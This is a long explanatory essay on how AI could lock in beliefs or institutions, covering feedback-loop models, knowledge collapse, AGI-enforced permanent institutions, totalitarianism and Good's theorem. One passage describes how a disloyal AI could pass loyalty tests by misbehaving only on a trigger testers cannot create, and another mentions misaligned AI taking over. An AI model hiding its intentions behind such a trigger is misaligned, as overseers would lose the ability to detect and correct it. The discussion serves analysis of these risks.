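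The loop becomes dangerous when the early errors are not independent. If everyone began with the same mistaken textbook, averaging over 100 people would leave the mistake in place, and the evidence against it would arrive too late to have much effect. The combined belief would also fail to keep up if the true value $\mu$ shifted after the fiftieth round, moving by less than 1 per cent of the shift. Qiu and colleagues assume independent errors and a fixed truth, so their proof covers neither case. But both cases follow from their update rule and seem a better reason to worry than the theorem itself.

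### Fact-checkers, sceptical users and rival AIs

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, work against the entrenchment of false beliefs. They leave open how these interact with the loop, but part of an answer seems to follow from their equations.

Above the threshold, fact-checkers who only add evidence at a steady rate will not help much, for the same reason that everyone's private measurements don't. In the example with $\rho$ at 1.1, confidence grows about 14,000-fold in 100 rounds, so a single correction at the end would need comparable precision to change people's minds.

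Lowering trust works much better. When trust is below the threshold, the model's beliefs converge to the truth from any starting point. If the users and the AI in the example reduced their trust from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, $\rho$ would fall to 0.9, and the accumulated false certainty would fade in about 90 rounds. The lock-in is therefore permanent only if people never learn that the AI is repeating their own views back to them, and a fact-checker who persuades them of this does more good than one who shows them a better measurement.

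At least in the model, people could discover the error by comparing their private estimate, which stays accurate throughout, with the combined belief. Real people rarely keep the two separate. Someone who has read about slugs, watched them and asked a chatbot about them probably has a single opinion and couldn't say which part came from which source.

A few sceptical users are not enough to break the loop. An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between users and drift slowly over time. False beliefs still persist as long as the sum of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ over all users stays above 1 by some margin. If 50 of the 100 users nearly ignored the AI, the other 50 could sustain the loop with mutual trust of 0.15.

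An AI with a hundred million users will not necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to scale down their trust as a group gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If developers trained the AI to give all its users together the weight of one person, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the product would reduce to $\lambda_2$. False beliefs would then persist only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. Nobody has measured $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for any real system, so it is unknown whether real systems are above or below the threshold.

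Personalised AI would break up the common source. Qiu and colleagues object that this would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But in their formula, a single user with a private AI has $N-1 = 1$, so $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ must exceed 1 for lock-in, a far stricter condition than trust of 0.1.

An AI shared by a political camp is a harder case, because it could have millions of users who trust it deeply. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines a future in which Trump supporters, the far left and the political centre each have their own reasoning AI. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, so few people use it. When the AIs bet against each other, the accurate one wins at first. The others then come to agree with it about precise near-term facts, but on everything else they develop worldviews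 that are hard to test or that make the bets look unimportant. Eventually most people are each permanently attached to one AI, and the long-term future becomes fairly predictable.

Although the sketch is not evidence that any of this will happen, it describes a lock-in that anyone watching only for a fall in diversity would miss, because society as a whole keeps its diversity of belief. It also gives a plausible reason why competition between sources might fail to correct them, because competition favours accuracy when people can soon check the results, which they cannot do for many beliefs about politics or religion.

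### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether the loop also appears when beliefs are sentences instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played each of 100 agents. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then revised their own views.

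Diversity fell on all four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite stances, the group always ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two clusters, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as having expertise and required agents to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, with no appeal to the complexity of the issue. These requirements would tend to push agents away from the middle. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether a group would have resisted evidence against its view. The researchers say future simulations should include new evidence.

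The researchers analysed real conversations from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through another website. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad categories near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity takes two randomly chosen concepts and finds the typical size of the smallest branch that contains both. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

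The researchers first asked whether diversity in users' messages fell over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell in both groups. The researchers suggest that people may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but concede that this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

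The second question was whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when OpenAI replaced one version of a model with another. If the loop is real, a version trained on newer human data should pass on more of what people picked up from its predecessor. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. For the last GPT-3.5 update, though, the downturn was not significant on four of the five alternative measures, and on one of those four the trend turned slightly upwards.

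The researchers then followed 181 to 272 individual heavy users, depending on the measure, and controlled for things like language and length of conversation. All six regressions showed less diversity after version changes, but only two were significant, and neither used the main measure.

Even the clear results support the hypothesis only indirectly. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, which would change what people ask about even if their beliefs stayed the same. Mentioning fewer concepts also doesn't mean holding fewer opinions, since two people who disagree about abortion use much the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They propose randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily. The WildChat data are consistent with a feedback loop, but they do not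 show that one has entrenched a false belief.

### Whether scientists can share too much

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a well-connected group can also go wrong without double-counting. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he simulated scientists who share their results with some of their colleagues. He concluded that in some circumstances a community is more reliable, though slower, when its members know less about each other's experiments.

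In the standard illustration, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then updates on their own results and those of their contacts using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The old drug's success rate is already known, so only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce new information. If every doctor hears every result, a run of bad luck with the new drug can convince all of them at once that it is worse. They then stop prescribing it, so they never get the evidence that would correct their mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some will probably miss the bad results and keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

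The doctors who give up on the new drug don't see how it would have worked for their patients, much as an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done. An AI that gave every doctor the same up-to-date summary of all results would turn the ring into a fully connected network.

Zollman's result depends heavily on the settings of his simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 new runs for each of a wide range of settings. Sparser communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. In Zollman's original simulations, the new option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. It takes about a million trials before a difference that small is twice its standard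 error. Rosenstock and colleagues add that there are ways to help researchers with problems this hard that don't have the drawbacks of restricting communication.

Zollman himself is also cautious in later work. Zollman (2009) showed that scientists who start with extreme beliefs and also hear little from others never come to agree, so diversity is useful only for a limited time. In a handbook chapter, Zollman (2025) concludes that the structure of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

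The Zollman effect is therefore a weak argument against a common source for most of medicine and engineering, but a stronger one for choices where data are scarce. There are fewer than 200 countries, each rarely tries a new constitution or economic system, and the results are hard to interpret. If a few early failures discouraged every government from an idea at the same time, it could be a long time before any of them tried it again.

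How a common source is built may matter more than whether one exists. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who each start with one piece of information and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people around them and the output of an AI. The AI trains on everyone's current beliefs. People reach a consensus with or without the AI, and the question is how close that consensus comes to the average of what they originally knew.

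The paper models a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group, so majority beliefs already get too much weight. An AI that retrains quickly picks up this distortion and feeds it back. Essentially no single weighting of its training data then improves the consensus under all the conditions the paper considers, which vary in how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, such weightings exist. Specialised AIs, each trained on the group with first-hand knowledge of a topic, always do better than no AI, and replacing them with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one topic. People in the model receive no evidence after the start, so the model can't show whether later discoveries would correct their beliefs.

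### When people stop finding things out

The lock-in model assumes that everyone keeps taking measurements, but people who can ask an AI may stop investigating for themselves, and then no new evidence would be gathered. Writers call the resulting decline "knowledge collapse". In a 2024 model by Andrew Peterson, people choose between traditional sources and cheaper AI answers that cluster around mainstream views. If enough people choose the AI answers, rarer knowledge drops out of public use, although people who see its value can still seek it out.

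*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which everyone interprets evidence correctly. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. When a doctor puts effort into a difficult diagnosis, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge, which mostly benefits other people. Her own benefit comes mainly from learning about the patient, so if an AI gives her a good recommendation for that patient, she sensibly makes less effort and adds less to medical knowledge.

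Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the dynamics to one equation. Writing $G$ for the stock of general knowledge, $\delta$ for the share that becomes obsolete each period, $e$ for average effort and $b$ for how much effort adds to the stock, it is

$$G_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,G_t + b\,e$$

People put less effort into learning for themselves as the AI becomes more accurate. They put in more effort as general knowledge grows, because that knowledge helps them learn from what they observe. For example, a doctor who knows no medicine learns little from examining a patient.

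An invented example shows how this can lead to lock-in. Suppose 10 per cent of knowledge becomes obsolete each year, and people's effort adds 0.08 when they make it. If everyone makes an effort, the stock settles at 0.8. Without AI, effort is worthwhile whenever the stock is above 0.2, so the community would recover from almost any setback. A fairly accurate AI might raise that threshold to 0.6. Nothing would seem to change, because the stock would stay at 0.8, but the community would have lost much of its capacity for correction. If a war or an epidemic then reduced the stock to 0.5, people would stop making an effort and it would decline to zero. If a still better AI raised the threshold to 0.9, the stock would decline to zero wherever it started.

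The full model has the same three regimes if effort responds strongly enough to the AI's accuracy. Greater accuracy at first makes people better off, but beyond some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit. The authors therefore consider deliberately making the AI's recommendations less precise. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (AI that acts on or advises about a user's own situation), followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible.

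Their more serious objection is that the whole result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may well have stopped working problems out in public, but they may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or used the time they saved for harder problems, which could add more to general knowledge than the old questions did.

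The model also represents people very simply. In a reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that it has identical cohorts follow one another without overlapping. She argues that including older people who live alongside the young would change its central results about stability. The model also assumes that AI can't replace human discovery. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that if AI systems generate some new knowledge themselves, a collapse leaves some knowledge instead of none. Their results hold only as long as this AI-generated knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human effort.

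One of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's results conflicts with the case against a common source. In their model, better pooling of what people have learned always makes people better off and collapse less likely, whereas in the lock-in model pooling drives the false certainty. The models differ in what people know about their sources. The first model assumes that everyone gives each source the weight it deserves, so nobody mistakes repeated information for new evidence.

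## The view that surveillance and exact copying could make institutions permanent

Institutions rarely stay faithful to their founders for long, because the founders die, their successors read the rules differently, and rebels or foreign armies sometimes destroy the institution. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all of these sources of change, allowing an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution could persist in a mistake even if everyone living under it had noticed, whereas self-fulfilling predictions and trusted common sources do harm because people don't notice the mistake.

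### How the institution would work

If the leaders of a dominant alliance wanted a constitution to bind their successors for ever, they would first have to record what they meant by it. A written text leaves too much out, because nobody can ask its writers about cases they didn't foresee. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a moral dilemma created by a recent technology. An AGI could store far more information about the leaders, discuss unusual cases with them at length, and later work out how they would probably have judged a new one. If engineers learn to emulate a whole human brain on a computer, the leaders could leave copies of their own minds.

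The alliance then has to protect these records. Digital error correction repairs small faults, such as a digit that flips by chance, and copies in many places protect against larger ones, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out every copy.

The constitution also has to be carried out, and rulers today depend for this on soldiers, police officers and officials who have their own aims. Many governments have fallen because the army launched a coup or declined to stop one. The alliance would give these jobs to aligned AGI systems, meaning systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, all military and police robots obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI that interprets it. If that AGI has changed, officials can start up an untouched copy of the original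 and compare the two. MacAskill likens this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Finally, the institution has to watch anyone who might overthrow it. Finnveden and his co-authors think this could take less surveillance than one might expect. The institution would only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space that it doesn't control. Surveillance would be easy because loyal AGI systems could far outnumber the people they watched. It would have to be more intrusive if some ideas could change the goals of the institution's own AI systems, or if the institution relied on an old but dependable kind of AI that a newer kind could defeat.

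### What majority voting removes and what it keeps

Much of the argument rests on the fact that copies can check one another. In the simplest arrangement, an odd number $n$ of copies answer the same question separately, and the institution adopts the majority's answer. If each copy errs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority errs with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

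If each copy errs independently 1 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong when at least two err, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. A majority of eleven is wrong when at least six err, which happens about 4 times in 10 billion. An institution that took one vote a day for a million years would get about 109,000 votes wrong with three copies. With eleven, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting any wrong.

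This protection requires few extra copies, because in this example every two added copies cut the error rate nearly thirtyfold. To be equally safe overall, a computation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many copies of each step as one with a million steps. Finnveden and his co-authors want to use the same method against *value drift*, a gradual change in what an AI system is trying to achieve. They compare it to the rule that two people must agree before launching a nuclear missile. When a question has too many possible answers for a simple vote, a few copies could propose plans and the majority could approve those it considers safe.

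Voting works only if the errors are independent, as Finnveden and his co-authors make clear. Copies of one system have the same design and training, so they are likely to have some faults in common. If there is a probability $c$ that every copy has the same fault, the majority errs with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,P_n$$

When $c$ is 1 in 1,000, three copies give a wrong answer about 1.3 times in 1,000. Eleven copies do so about once in 1,000, and a million copies would do no better.

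A fault in the founders' values is worse still, because the institution has no reason to treat it as a fault. If a government in 1850 had built such an institution to protect elections in which only men could vote, one copy might later hear the arguments for women's suffrage and find them convincing. The other ten would think its goals had drifted, so they would outvote it and reset it, preserving the founders' mistake.

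Even persuading a large majority of the AI systems might not change an institution's values, unless its founders allowed for revision in advance. When the systems test one another for drift, the testers may encounter the same argument that changed the system they are testing. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that if a few testers suspect this, they could raise an alarm and have every system, including the other testers, reset to the old values. In the invented example, ten copies might come to favour women's suffrage and the eleventh could still have them all reset.

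### Briefing a judge who has missed everything

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change its goals. An AGI that governs anything has to keep learning, and this could change its values. If its values were a separate component, it could perhaps learn facts without its values changing. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's might be too. The meaning of the concepts in its instructions could also change. For example, an AGI whose task is to protect citizens might have to decide whether the emulation of a dead citizen's brain counts as a citizen.

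The main answer to this problem is resetting, because a copy fresh from storage can't have drifted. But that copy also has no information about events since its creation. Someone has to brief it, and the choice of facts could decide the verdict. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore propose briefing several copies, each with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. A verdict that depends on the order would indicate an error. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies.

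A less-informed copy could also read an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and object if that reasoning breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. But almost any good decision can seem terrible when a summary leaves out a crucial fact, so the less-informed copy would have to be very slow to object, or the institution would need a strict test of what makes a summary accurate.

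Finnveden and his co-authors say that whether a change of mind is drift or learning depends on the goal, and that an institution that was worried enough could avoid the question. If an argument kept causing trouble, weak AI systems could learn to recognise it and keep it away from the other systems. The institution could also ban philosophy that might unsettle its values, or stop technological and social change altogether. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection could last indefinitely if nobody reflected on them.

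Here the institution would destroy error signals on purpose, unlike the employer who loses them by accident because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Random trials can help such an employer, but an institution that regards new evidence as a danger would forbid them. However, an institution that halted technology too early could never leave Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable within a few billion years.

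The proposal also needs a way to test whether AI systems are loyal. Testers could place copies in simulated crises and see whether they betray the institution, or read the copies' internal computations for signs of bad intentions. A disloyal system might still pass by behaving badly only in situations that it can recognise but the testers can't create. For example, it could wait until it saw the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising a system whenever such a signal appears, and they hope that better tools for reading its computations would also help. They acknowledge that constant resetting and testing would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did it to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

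### What has ended totalitarian regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan draws a similar worry from twentieth-century history in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts published earlier on the economics site Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky.

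Caplan thinks succession did the most to change the Soviet and Chinese regimes. A dictator can't be sure that the next leader will believe in the system, especially if potential successors can see that people in other countries are richer and happier. Cutting them off from the outside world would protect their faith, but it would also leave the country dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears technologies that help with succession. He also fears a move towards world government, because it would remove both the rivals a country could fall behind and the better-off neighbours its people could envy.

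80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists several such technologies in its summary of Caplan's argument. Medicine could keep a leader alive longer, and better screening could pick out successors who truly believe. Surveillance could find opponents, and behavioural engineering could reduce their number. An AGI that never aged would remove the problem of succession.

Three regimes are a small sample, and it isn't clear how much ageing matters for dictators in general. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they didn't age. That average includes many rulers whom rivals would overthrow long before old age, so Caplan could still be right that succession was decisive for a few unusually secure regimes. But the finding suggests that immortality alone wouldn't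 make most dictatorships last.

Caplan himself wasn't very alarmed. His chapter appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance and social change, and that no totalitarian state has come close.

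### Rulers who don't die and subjects who don't object

MacAskill adds several ways in which powerful people could keep control of the future, including immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might have lasted indefinitely. But the copies might have fought one another. Finnveden and his co-authors note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person would want its own happiness, and each Stalin might have wanted to be in charge.

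Rulers could also design their successors. Most future minds may be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to support it, because someone had designed them to, than to secretly hate it, as people usually imagine in a dystopia. Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* that the regimes he studied needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A ruler who could design willing servants would need neither that brutality nor surveillance.

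This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and a generation with better ideas replaces them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If well-meaning parents and companies gave every new mind the moral views of their own time, nobody would grow up disagreeing with those views. People's beliefs would become less diverse and people would become more predictable, and fewer of them would be able to detect society's mistakes.

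MacAskill also expects people to become able to modify themselves. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of a faith that no evidence could ever change his mind, and social pressure might lead others to do the same with a political loyalty. Someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, has no reason to undo the change. Such changes matter most if the people who make them will hold power for a very long time.

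Fewer surprises would then disturb those in control. New inventions have often upset the powerful, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism. Such shocks would end at *technological maturity*, when a civilisation has invented everything important that it can. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee floods, epidemics and the consequences of their own plans. This foresight is the essay's clearest case of reduced uncertainty leading to lock-in, because leaders who make fewer mistakes are less likely to lose power through one.

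MacAskill describes how a world government could secure power in stages. A government that can probably keep power for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. Twenty such steps would cover about ten million years. But if each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, all twenty would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time. The argument therefore works only if each step is more likely to succeed than the last. MacAskill expects the government's technology to keep improving, which makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

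Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. If the future will turn out either very good or worthless, with even odds today, such a fall could happen in at least two ways. There could be a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing, which would reduce variance by a third on average. Or the century could be certain to shift the odds of a good future, either up to about 79 per cent or down to about 21. Only the first case involves a chance of permanent lock-in, because in the second both outcomes remain possible whichever way the odds shift.

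MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He based the figure on personal judgement, not calculation, and says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. The figure also concerns how good the future is, so it would not reflect a lock-in that ruled out many possible societies of equal value.

### Whether anyone could build it, and whether anyone would

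Finnveden and his co-authors argue that permanent institutions are feasible, but mostly don't address whether they are likely. They think the arguments about preserving information and fending off disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems could be made to pursue the stored values faithfully, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely. Barring interference from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

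The plan depends on solving alignment, which remains an unsolved problem. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. AGI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could forbid competitors from using anything else. The AI's values would not have to match its makers' exactly either. A group might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to an AGI over an endless series of imperfect handovers to its descendants. If alignment fails, they expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, so this failure would not mean that human politics carries on as before.

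The view also assumes that one institution dominates the world, at least for a time. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky treats this assumption as the weakest part of the case. He had argued in an earlier series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and he describes the series' treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what is going on. It could even weaken the wish for improvement, since a society with little left to improve might decide to keep things as they were. But a government with total control at home could still be attacked from abroad, an objection the economist Robin Hanson had raised on his blog.

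Karnofsky sees three ways military competition might end. The first country to develop very advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first could keep them. MacAskill makes the same point about defence and adds that two countries could bind themselves with an AGI-enforced treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. These possibilities make lock-in conceivable without a single world government, but each depends on facts about future technology that nobody knows.

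If competition continues, the future may still be predictable in some respects, and it could become locked in without anyone choosing it. Karnofsky thinks competition could favour beings that do little except work and fight for resources, until they populate most of the galaxy.

The argument that someone would eventually build a permanent institution relies partly on time. If the chance of entering a stable state were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of it happening would be about 63 per cent within a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent within ten thousand. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, because a few years under one that favours it could be enough. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that if every such state became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest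 that something about the world had already stabilised.

People could want such an institution for good reasons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. Their examples of goals an AGI could preserve include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a guarantee of democratic decision-making. A free society that refused every permanent commitment could lose its freedom to a group that made one. Karnofsky likewise thinks a truly open future might need deliberate measures to prevent lock-in and enforce some diversity and even randomness.

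## The view that better information makes errors easier to correct

A regulator that doesn't know a drug is harmful has no reason to withdraw it. Many people therefore see forecasts, records and AI as ways to protect a society's capacity for correction. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known formal argument for this view in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), where he proved that a rational decision-maker can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

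### Good's theorem

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a drug already on sale is harmful. The regulator values keeping a safe drug on sale at 10, keeping a harmful one on sale at −20, and withdrawing the drug at 0 either way. Keeping it on sale has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the regulator keeps it.

The regulator could first search hospital records at no cost. The search raises an alarm for 90 per cent of harmful drugs and 10 per cent of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the drug is harmful rises to about 69 per cent, and the regulator withdraws it. If there is no alarm, the drug stays on sale. There is a 72 per cent chance that the drug is safe and raises no alarm, and a 2 per cent chance that it is harmful and raises none. The expected value is now 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.8, so the search adds 2.8.

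A poor search that raised an alarm for 15 per cent of harmful drugs and 10 per cent of safe ones would neither help nor do harm, because the regulator would keep the drug whatever the search found.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the general proof. Let $P(H_i)$ be the probability of hypothesis $i$, $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ the probability of seeing result $k$ if that hypothesis is true, and $u_{ij}$ the value of act $j$ if it is true. Then

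$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked is free to choose the same act whatever the result. The left side is larger unless a single act is best for every result. Torsell writes that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

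Good's proof assumes that making the observation has no drawback in itself, and that the decision-maker has exact probabilities, revises them correctly and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even for exact probabilities, and that gathering evidence is rational only when it makes the act depend on the answer to a question. Wheeler explains in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that the usual defence is that learning has a hidden drawback in the apparent exceptions.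 For example, someone who learns the ending of a detective novel before deciding whether to read it loses some of the pleasure of reading it.

Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees an improvement only in expectation, calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities. In the drug example, the search has an 8 per cent chance of making the regulator withdraw a safe drug. False certainty is a more serious problem, because a regulator that gave harm a probability of zero would see no point in searching, and no alarm could change its mind. A regulator with no power to withdraw the drug would also gain nothing from the search, because it would have only one option.

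### How scientists found the ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists forecast a worldwide loss of about 1 per cent a decade, too small to distinguish from natural variation for ten years or more.

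In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had already fallen considerably. By 1984 the ozone layer above their Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. They suggested that chlorine was responsible and that extreme cold made Antarctica unusually sensitive to it. They also pointed out that the reassuring forecasts came from models of latitude 30° north, and that people often accepted those forecasts by default as global estimates.

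A NASA satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978, yet NASA wasn't the first to report the loss. The popular explanation is that NASA's software threw out the low readings because they were outside the expected range. *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a school text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives this explanation. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, gave it too in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

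The story is mostly wrong. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace it and, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), printed a letter from McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone, but kept them. In mid-1984, while processing the data for October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags and compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but NASA had no reason to distrust it and doubted its own satellite instead. Later South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings, and in December 1984 the team submitted a summary of them to a conference planned for the following August.

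McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, and Farman remembered events differently. He said in an interview that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data without anyone looking at it. But the conference summary predates Farman's paper by five months, so somebody at NASA must have looked at the data. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) blames poor communication between research groups more than overconfidence in software. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings at Halley. His letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments, and the Halley data weren't in the archive that NASA used for checking.

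Sharing data better would probably have led to an earlier discovery. The case also supports keeping several independent sources, because a faulty reading from one trusted station delayed NASA for months, while a group unknown to NASA's satellite team found the same loss.

### From discovery to treaty

Countries signed the Vienna Convention two months before Farman's paper. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes the convention as an agreement to share information on CFCs and to regulate them if there was a clear scientific case for doing so. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), negotiations on limits began in December 1986, and dozens of countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

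People disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery spurred governments on. Benedick recalls that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it didn't fit the models and could have had natural causes. Bhartia and McPeters also think it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it greatly helped win acceptance for phasing out ozone-depleting gases.

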